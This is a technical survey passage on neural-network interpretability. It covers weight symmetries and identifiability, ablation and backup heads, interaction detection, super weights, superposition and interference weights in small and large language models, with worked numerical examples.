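Each term of the Jacobian J consists of products of weights along paths through the network, so rescaling cancels out. In the example above, both sets of weights give a J of (1, 1) when both inputs are positive, (1, 0) when only x₁ is, and (0, 1) when only x₂ is. Olah calls the Jacobian, taken over many data points, "in some sense" a natural canonical form of the parameters, because it also records which units are active together. He has low confidence in this idea and expects superposition to blur the Jacobian of real models.

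The proposal concerns single layers. This restriction matters because the Jacobian of a whole network is the derivative of its function, so two deep networks that compute the same function by different steps have the same Jacobian wherever it exists. Researchers can use Jacobians to distinguish the two mechanisms only if they compute them layer by layer.

Passing the symmetry test is only a minimum requirement. The connection-weight score passes because it is a sum of path products, but it can still miss an input's effect entirely.

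### When a function fixes its weights

Weights can also differ in ways other than reordering and rescaling and still compute the same function, which makes the problem more serious. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and biases, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so outgoing weights of 14 and −10 give the same output as 3 and 1. Identifiability theorems, which address whether a function determines its weights up to the known symmetries, have to exclude such cases.

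Sussmann's classic 1992 result covers networks with S-shaped non-linearities. As Grillo and Montúfar (2026) summarise it in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, weights can be ambiguous if the network is larger than its function requires, and the smallest version is unique under certain conditions. Fefferman and Markel extended this to deep tanh networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*. They showed that two such networks with the same outputs are the same up to reordering and sign flips if, in both, no weight or bias is zero, no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions.

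ReLU networks are harder to analyze. Their functions consist of flat pieces that meet at folds, where some unit switches on or off. Folds from the first hidden layer are straight, and folds from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. Phuong and Lampert (2020) used this geometry in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* to study networks with one output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before it. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose function fixes its weights up to reordering and rescaling, among networks that avoid certain degenerate cases. No further symmetry therefore works for every setting of the weights, though this doesn't establish that a typical trained network is identifiable.

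Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this geometry to recover weights from a network's outputs alone. They queried the network along random lines to find points where its slope changes, then fitted a flat surface to each fold. The equation of a straight fold gives a first-layer unit's weights and bias up to a constant, and the amount by which a later fold bends gives the weight between two units. The method works only if the folds of connected units cross and neighbouring regions have different linear functions. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, with very high accuracy. Before comparing the recovered weights with the true ones, they scaled every unit's weights to the same length. The same scaling would turn both versions of the example above into ReLU(x₁)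 + ReLU(x₂).

Sometimes the function does not determine the missing second-layer weights. If a unit is active only on inputs where an earlier unit outputs zero, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect. The weight matrix would still show a connection, possibly a large one, that never carries a signal. Rolnick and Körding show that such networks form a set of positive measure, so random weights can produce them with a probability above zero.

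In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated how common additional symmetries are in networks with random weights. The probability that a network had none fell towards zero with depth and rose towards one with width. Grillo and Montúfar have since proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer has a whole region of identifiable weight settings. This does not show that most weight settings are identifiable, and they also found regions where the weights are ambiguous even though no unit is superfluous. Checking each pair of neighbouring layers is not enough to establish identifiability, because Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which every pair is identifiable but the whole network is not.

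Where identifiability holds, there is almost no difference between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness, because a second network of the same architecture that gives the same output on a whole region of inputs must also work in the same way. Few explanations meet these conditions, since they match the model only approximately, on a sample of inputs, and are rarely networks of the same architecture.

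### One network, many explanations

Even when the weights are fixed, they can have several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

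They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. One computes "A or B, but not both" and the other "A without B, or B without A". To test whether particular units carry out a step of an algorithm, they replaced those units' activations with activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 ways of placing the algorithms in the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

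As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

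These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so many accounts will fit it. A circuit with one unnecessary connection also counts separately from the same circuit without it. The success of two different algorithms is harder to dismiss. It does not result from rescaling or reordering, so a canonical form for the weights would not help.

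Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it's enough for an explanation to predict the model's behaviour and let people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If a single explanation is wanted, they doubt that choosing the simplest is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different account for having one more unit. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify every part it leaves out.

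The comparison with mechanics works only if the explanations agree about every possible experiment, and Méloux and colleagues test only some of the changes a researcher could make to a network. Two explanations that place the same step in different units will often imply different results when one of those units fails. Breaking that unit would therefore distinguish them, just as a failed step distinguishes insertion sort from merge sort.

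## How non-linearities make a weight's effect depend on the input

Rescaling a hidden unit leaves the product of the weights along a path unchanged, but that product affects the output only while the unit is on. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit that is on for input x and a 0 for every unit that is off. Applying ReLU then amounts to multiplying by D(x):

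f(x) = W₂·D(x)·(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂

The weights that actually apply to the inputs, or effective weights, are therefore the layer's Jacobian again, now written as a matrix product:

W₂·D(x)·W₁

The connection-weight score, W₂W₁, leaves out the matrix D(x), so it is correct only for inputs that switch on every hidden unit. A deeper network has one such matrix per hidden layer, so with two hidden layers the effective weights are W₃·D₂(x)·W₂·D₁(x)·W₁. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, point out that changes in these matrices are the only source of non-linearity in a ReLU network. Inputs that switch on the same units share the same effective weights and constant.

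*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that a deep ReLU network is therefore equivalent to a finite list of linear models, each valid in its own region of the input space. This list would be a perfectly faithful global explanation, and every entry would be as readable as a regression, but its length is a problem. Cheng and colleagues cite an upper bound on the number of regions that grows as n^(pL), for p inputs and L hidden layers of at most n units. For 10 inputs and three layers of 100 units, this gives 10⁶⁰. The true number may be far smaller, but they note that a trained network can have a nearly separate pattern of active units for each input.

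### Exclusive or, worked by hand

Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The network has three regions:

| x₁ + x₂ | Units on | Effective weights | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | neither | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | first | 1, 1 | 0 |
| above 1 | both | −1, −1 | 2 |

The connection-weight score is 1·1 + 1·(−2) = −1 for each input, which is correct only in the last region. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ = 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when x₂ = 1. A partial dependence plot would be flat because it shows the average of these two effects, which is zero.

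The size of the interaction is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which is zero if each input has the same effect whatever the other's value. For this network it is −2, but changing the bias from −1 to 0 makes it zero. Both units then switch on at the same point, and on these four inputs the function becomes −(x₁ + x₂), with outputs 0, −1, −1 and −2. No weight has changed, so someone who read only the weights could not tell XOR from a negative sum.

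An interaction doesn't always need biases. The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) has none and also outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners, although its connection-weight scores are both zero. The two networks differ between the corners. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

Biases also supply the constants in the table. At (1, 1), the effective weights contribute −2 to the output and the constant adds 2, so the effective weights alone don't explain the result. ReLU networks without biases have no constants, so their output is exactly the effective weights times the input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extended this to language models, many of which have no biases in their linear layers. For one prompt, Golden held the attention shares, the normalisation factors and the non-linear part of each activation function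 at the values they took on that prompt. With these fixed, the model is linear, and Golden computed one matrix per input token. Together, the matrices reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' main directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge", and to possible next words, such as "most".

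This is a local explanation, since the matrices differ for every prompt and fail even for slightly different inputs. A single Swish unit, whose output is z·sigmoid(z), shows why. At z = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, and freezing it there gives 0.88·z, which has the correct output of 1.76 but a slope of only 0.88. The true slope is 1.09, because raising z also raises the sigmoid, an effect the frozen version leaves out.

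### Saturation, softmax and normalisation

A unit is saturated when its output has stopped responding to its inputs. Take the network

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The network outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when either or both are 1. At (1, 1) the hidden unit is off, and its input would have to rise by more than 1 to switch it on. So the effective weights are zero, and setting either input to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes a similar test with images, in which either of two patches was enough for the full prediction. One explanation method, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, usually selected just one of the patches. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the other patch.

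In attention, raising one position's score in the softmax lowers the shares of all the other positions. The effect of changing a score also depends on the position's current share, α. A small rise in the score raises the share by about α(1 − α) times as much, and this factor is close to zero when α is near 0 or 1. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small share becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). For α = 0.001, that is a rise of 6.9, which takes the share to 0.5. A linear estimate from the initial slope would give 0.008.

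Researchers often use such linear estimates. In attribution patching, they use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, which avoids rerunning the model for every component. *AtP* (2024) reports that this shortcut missed many important queries and keys because a saturated softmax made their gradients tiny. The paper fixed this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) applied a warning test to all kinds of components and flagged the linear estimate for 7.0% of them in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting only those estimates for curvature reduced the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1%, respectively. Most components passed at the chosen threshold, but finding out which ones requires data as well as weights.

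Normalisation layers divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, so each part's effect depends on all the others. Suppose the stream holds the values 3 and 4, and the layer divides by the vector's length, 5, giving 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the part that wrote the 4, the length drops to 3 and the first result rises from 0.6 to 1, even though the part that wrote the 3 is unchanged. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this effect in real models. Ablating an attention head tended to shrink the stream, so the final normalisation amplified what was left and hid some of the damage.

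### Parts that cancel or replace each other

Ablation can understate a part's role not only because of normalisation but also because other parts compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one attention layer of a language model at a time and found that another layer compensated. In a well-documented case, the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small, three attention heads write the correct name to the output, and the logit gap between the right and wrong names is 2.57. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three heads changes the gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

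Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. They therefore ablated each remaining head twice, with and without the three main heads in place, and ranked the heads by how much larger their effect was without the main heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model alone. When they removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that the removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads they removed and not just on the amount of damage.

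Backup is a logical OR, like the saturated network above. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that a standard approach to circuit discovery cannot fully recover OR gates. Circuits found with different random seeds also varied less when the search covered OR gates properly. This suggests that circuits for the same task differ partly because the search chooses arbitrarily between a part and its backup.

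Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after an ablation. They gave four language models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the model's verdict. Then they varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons from its normal value (1) through no signal (0) to the opposite signal (−1), and measured what later parts contributed to the verdict. A part that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some level. Instead, the contributions were close to a straight line:

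E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they counteract the main neurons when the model is intact. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at other strengths well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined.

Such a counterweight can look like a backup. In an invented example, a main part adds 10 to the output, and a later part subtracts 0.4 for every unit the main part adds, so the output is 6. Removing the main part lowers the output by only 6, because the subtraction disappears with it. Removing only the later part raises the output by 4. The two separate losses sum to 6 − 4 = 2, but removing both parts lowers the output by 6. Gong and colleagues' finding that joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate losses therefore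 doesn't prove that a backup was dormant. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in the John-and-Mary circuit. Seven followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence so far favours their account for these heads, though the law holds only between −1 and 1, beyond which the response saturates.

Using only the weights, they also compared the direction in which a main neuron writes to the residual stream with the direction from which each later part reads. The alignment between the two directions had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope, but it does not reveal the slope's sign. A reader of the weights would therefore learn which parts are strongly coupled but not whether they cancel or reinforce each other.

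### Detecting interactions from the weights

If single weights can't describe how inputs interact, perhaps combinations of them can. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, started from the fact that two inputs can interact only if both feed into some common hidden unit, directly or through earlier units. Separate paths simply add up at the output. Their score for a pair of inputs i and j looks for shared units in the first hidden layer:

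ω(i,j) = Σₕ z(h)·min(|w(i,h)|, |w(j,h)|)

The minimum is zero if either input has no connection to unit h. The factor z(h) measures how strongly the unit can affect the output, and is found by multiplying the absolute values of all the later weight matrices. With one hidden layer, it is |v(h)|. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the score.

Tsang and colleagues trained networks on data from ten formulas with known interactions and checked whether their score ranked the interacting pairs above the others. It did so 92% of the time on average, compared with 87% for Additive Groves, a much slower method based on decision trees, and 70% to 76% for three other statistical methods. On California house prices, one of the strongest pairs was longitude and latitude, which makes sense because prices depend on location.

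The score has limits that small networks make visible:

| Network | Interaction on the four inputs | Connection-weight scores | Interaction score ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | −2 | −1, −1 | 3 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | −1, −1 | 3 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 2, 2 | 2 |

The score correctly detects the interaction in XOR, which the connection-weight score misses. But it gives the same value when the bias is zero and the interaction has disappeared from these inputs. This second network still has an interaction where x₁ + x₂ changes sign, so the score isn't wrong for all possible inputs. The third network equals x₁ + x₂ everywhere and has no interaction. Tsang and colleagues discuss this kind of cancellation and consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in a trained network. Partial cancellation seems much more likely, and taking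 absolute values hides it. As they prove, z(h) is only an upper limit on the unit's effect.

They also report that correlated inputs can produce false or missed interactions, and that the method can mistake three pairwise interactions for one three-way interaction. In some networks, an input's individual effect showed up as a false interaction with other inputs. Adding a separate small network for each input mostly fixed this, but it hid a real interaction in one of the ten formulas. Accuracy on that formula fell from 98% to 70%.

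Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) developed a successor to the 2017 method in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*. They add connections to an empty network in order of size, largest first. A group of inputs gets a high score if it connects to the output early and another input joins it only much later. On the ten formulas, its average accuracy was 95.7%, against 95.1% for the 2017 method on the same networks, a small difference given how much the results varied. Both methods were sensitive to how strongly training penalised large weights. The newer method also has a weakness that the older one avoids: rescaling a ReLU unit can change its scores, because it compares individual weights with each other.

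These tests, like the simulations of the older importance scores, check a method's results against the data, not the network. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) describes a standard synthetic test in which only one pair of inputs interacts. The study measured interactions in the network's outputs, not its weights. In an ordinary MLP, the true pair accounted for only 31% of the total interaction strength, and the rest belonged to pairs that don't interact in the data. A weight-based method that reported those extra pairs would score worse on such a test, even though it described the network correctly.

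Researchers have begun to combine weights with activations when studying language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much the features in a small story-writing model interfere with each other at each MLP neuron. The measure multiplies weights by how strongly the features are currently active, since a feature that is absent from the input cannot interact with anything. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's input from features. Keeping just that feature at each neuron of the middle layer preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, so an account that treats the features one at a time would miss most of what the layer does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) estimates interactions between pieces of weight matrices that share neurons, but cautions that the estimates don't measure how much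 the interactions affect the model's output. Bilinear layers don't need such estimates, because their interactions can be read directly from the weights.

### Super weights

A few individual weights have a very large effect on a model's performance. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the billions of weights in Llama-7B to zero, and the model could no longer write coherent text. Its perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The paper reports such "super weights" in several other models, never more than six in one model, and always in the second matrix of an MLP layer.

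Yu and colleagues found that the super weight multiplies an already large activation and produces an enormous one, which the residual stream carries through all later layers at the same size and position whatever the prompt. When they removed the weight but restored this activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Without the weight, probability shifts to common function words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

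Someone who knows this weight's value and location can predict that the model will fail without it, but learns almost nothing about how the model chooses "cold". The researchers discovered even the shift towards function words by running the damaged model, not by reading the weight.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. They then zeroed the two largest weights of the same kind in five other models and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this doesn't follow, because they chose these weights by size alone. The original method looks for the activation spikes that super weights cause. The experiment does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Removing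 the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm, although they were larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83).

A super weight connects one hidden unit to one coordinate of the residual stream, but the important part may be the direction in which the unit writes, rather than that single weight. Llama models use RMSNorm, so the whole stream can be rotated, with the weights adjusted to match, without changing the model's output. Such a rotation would spread the connection over all of the unit's outgoing weights, and zeroing any one of them would then probably do little harm. This fits with *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025), which explains tokens with unusually large activations through the main directions of whole layers. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, proposes that such outliers work with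 softmax and normalisation layers to rescale all the other activations. If so, a super weight matters largely because it helps set the number by which normalisation divides the other activations.

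## Features that share weights, and the interference this causes

Many hidden units, or neurons, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The online post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation. That is weaker evidence, since GPT-4 may have explained some neurons badly. A weight attached to a polysemantic neuron serves all of the neuron's meanings, so no single description of the weight is right.

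Neurons can be polysemantic without their features interfering. Suppose two features have the values a and b, and each has its own neuron. Rotating this arrangement by 45° produces the neurons 0.71·(a − b) and 0.71·(a + b). Both are polysemantic, but the features' directions are still at right angles, so rotating back recovers a and b exactly. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the features' directions, not the neurons' responses. The directions must overlap, and some method must still be able to read each feature's value with acceptable accuracy.

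### More features than dimensions

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, no rotation can give every feature its own neuron. The standard account of this comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = W·x
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. When five features were always active, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When five equally important features were each active only 5% of the time, the network stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

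Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the cost. Let A, B and C have directions of length one at 120° to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap of two directions is their dot product, which is −0.5 for every pair. Reading A therefore also picks up −0.5 times B and −0.5 times C:

| Active features | Stored vector | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
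| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the false readings and the result is exact. When two are active, each reading drops to half its true value. When all three are active, the stored vector is the same as when none are, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases, as Shi and colleagues point out.

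Such errors add little to the training loss when features are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues show this with two features stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are active. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p if the model keeps one feature and always outputs zero for the other. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with one feature dropped. The non-linearity is essential because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

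In larger spaces the individual overlaps are smaller, but there are many more of them. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps sum to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. With 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.06. One overlap of that size causes little interference, but the effects can add up because each direction can overlap with 4,095 others.

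Overlap between features can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how correlated features can have overlapping directions that reinforce the correct reading, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. A method that removed every overlap would therefore also remove some useful signal.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks behave like noisy, compressed versions of much larger networks in which each feature has its own neuron. They found that networks can also compute in superposition, using absolute value as their example. Even a function that is easy to read from seven parameters can therefore become hard to find once it shares its units. They consider it very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks.

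### Virtual weights

If researchers have found the right features, they can describe the network by the connections between features instead of between neurons. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature, token or unit on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them. In the simplest case, it is the dot product of the direction in which one feature writes to the residual stream and the direction from which another reads. Rotating the whole stream leaves this product unchanged, so virtual weights avoid one of the ambiguities of raw weights.

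They don't avoid superposition, as a small example shows. Suppose a network should copy A and B at full strength and C at 0.4 of its strength. With three dimensions, it would need only three non-zero virtual weights: 1, 1 and 0.4. If the features have to pass through the two-dimensional space above, the virtual weights become:

| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
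| To output B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To output C | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

With a ReLU at each output, the network is correct when only one feature is active. The six negative numbers exist only because three features share two dimensions. Four of them are larger in magnitude than the real weight for C, so a reader who sorted the table by magnitude would conclude that B suppresses output A more strongly than C drives its own output.

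The weight from B to output A cuts that output from 1 to 0.5 when A and B occur together. If they never do, the weight changes no output, because ReLU would give zero anyway. Researchers call such harmful or useless connections interference weights. The table alone can't show whether this one is harmful or useless, because that depends on the data.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the idea under the name weight superposition. It proposed that a network's actual weight matrix is approximately a sum over ideal weights, each spread across the directions of the two features it connects:

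W ≈ Σᵢⱼ W*(i,j)·uᵢ⊗vⱼ

Here W*(i,j) is the ideal weight from feature i to feature j, and uᵢ and vⱼ are their directions. If the formula were right, recovering the ideal weights would be a linear problem with well-studied methods. Olah, Turner and Conerly came to doubt the formula in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). In their counterexample, two features share one dimension with opposite directions, as in h = f₁ − f₂, and the network should double both. A single weight of 2 does this, since doubling h doubles either feature, but the formula adds the two ideal weights and gives 4. They suspect the true rule is often closer to taking the larger of the two weights than to adding them.

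### Separating real weights from interference

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight that a larger network without superposition would have. By this definition, the whole −0.5 from B to output A is interference, whatever the data. In the second, a weight is interference if ablating it does not increase the loss. The second definition is easier to apply to a real model, because nobody knows the model's ideal weights, but its result depends on the dataset.

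They first compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the network to recover them. Only 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights are real in this task, one for each feature's connection to itself. They then trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier study of a one-layer language model had found a similar pattern, which suggested that the model had interference weights too.

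In that toy network, size alone separates most of the real weights from the rest. But in the language model, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had plausible and implausible weights that overlapped in size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues built a second toy task with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Each output depends on only a few inputs, so only about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights should be real. The overlap appeared only in networks that had not finished training, so it may partly reflect incomplete training and not just too few dimensions.

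Another of their experiments helps explain why a useless weight can be large. They divided 200 features into two groups that never occurred together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within a group, and some were very large and negative. A weight between features that never occur together doesn't increase the training loss, so training doesn't keep it small.

Measuring the loss for every virtual weight takes too much compute in a large model, so Olah and colleagues also tried four substitutes that need less: the weight's size, its average effect, its average effect weighted towards strong responses in the target, and how often both ends are active. The substitutes did much better when judged by how much of the total loss effect they captured than by how many real weights they found. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the second toy task in *Matryoshka attribution*,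 changing it only by freezing the weights that compress the features. Their method scores each virtual weight, repeatedly keeps a random number of the highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to lower the resulting loss. It easily beat all four substitutes, as did a method based on averaged gradients. Keeping only its top-scoring weights gave a lower loss than the intact network, so the discarded weights had been raising the loss on balance. Because the method removes many weights at once, it can also account for interactions that single ablations miss.

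### Reweighting by joint activity

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic met the same problem while tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a smaller 18-layer model. A feature that prepares the model to output the name of a game had many large virtual weights to features with no obvious connection to games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a substantial share of even the very largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. They therefore reweighted each connection by the activations of its two ends. For a virtual weight V from feature i to feature j, with activations aᵢ and aⱼ, the result is

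TWERA = V·E[aᵢ·aⱼ]/E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over the data. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. As an invented example, a weight of 5 between features that are never active together gets a score of 0. A weight of 0.5 gets a score of 1 if the source has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active. For the game feature, this ranking moved related concepts up and removed many unrelated ones.

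TWERA also ranked some extremely small virtual weights at the top, which means their high scores came mostly from the features' joint activity. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the scores depend on the dataset and can differ greatly from the original weights, so TWERA isn't a reliable way to read the weights alone. The formula also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the weight responsible scores zero despite its importance.

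The researchers had more success when they restricted the analysis to features active in two-digit addition, where most of the plain virtual weights made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 strengthened features for sums ending in 5. This description holds for thousands of sums but not for the model's other behavior.

### A language model as 331 million virtual weights

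In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified a particular interference weight in a trained transformer and measured the harm it did, which none of the work above had done. They made the model small enough to examine thoroughly, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a substitute with 4,096 sparsely active features, and added the transcoder's error back so that the outputs stayed the same.

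The model has no normalisation layers, so each path through it has a fixed product of matrices. Multiplying these out gives six families of virtual weights. The input side has 5,120 entries, one for each token and one for each of 1,024 positions in the text, and there are four attention heads:

| Connection | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, direct | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
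| Inputs to features, direct | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. The expansion adds no information, because all of these weights are products of the same 2.9 million parameters. This sharing also causes interference, because training can't adjust one weight without changing many others.

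Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, estimated as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it. For a weight w that feeds directly into the logit of token j, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½·w²·E[s²·pⱼ·(1 − pⱼ)]

Here s is the source's activation, which is 1 when an input token is present, and pⱼ is the model's probability for token j. A large weight can have almost no effect if pⱼ is small. When s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 contributes 0.000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.08. For weights that feed into features, they recompute whether the feature would switch on or off without the weight, so this measure can detect inhibition, which TWERA misses.

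The other property, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when they ablate the weight. It is negative if the model does better without it. For weights into the logits, there is an exact formula:

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ·(1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w·1(j is the next token)]

The last factor is 1 if token j comes next and 0 otherwise. With the earlier weight of 1 and probability of 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 when token j comes next and lowers it by 0.14 when it doesn't. The weight therefore helps overall if token j comes next in more than about 14% of these cases. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random samples.

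### Are the largest weights the main ones?

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN", although no single path through the model ranks "E" first. The top-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. But all three paths give "E" a fairly high score, so its total score is the highest.

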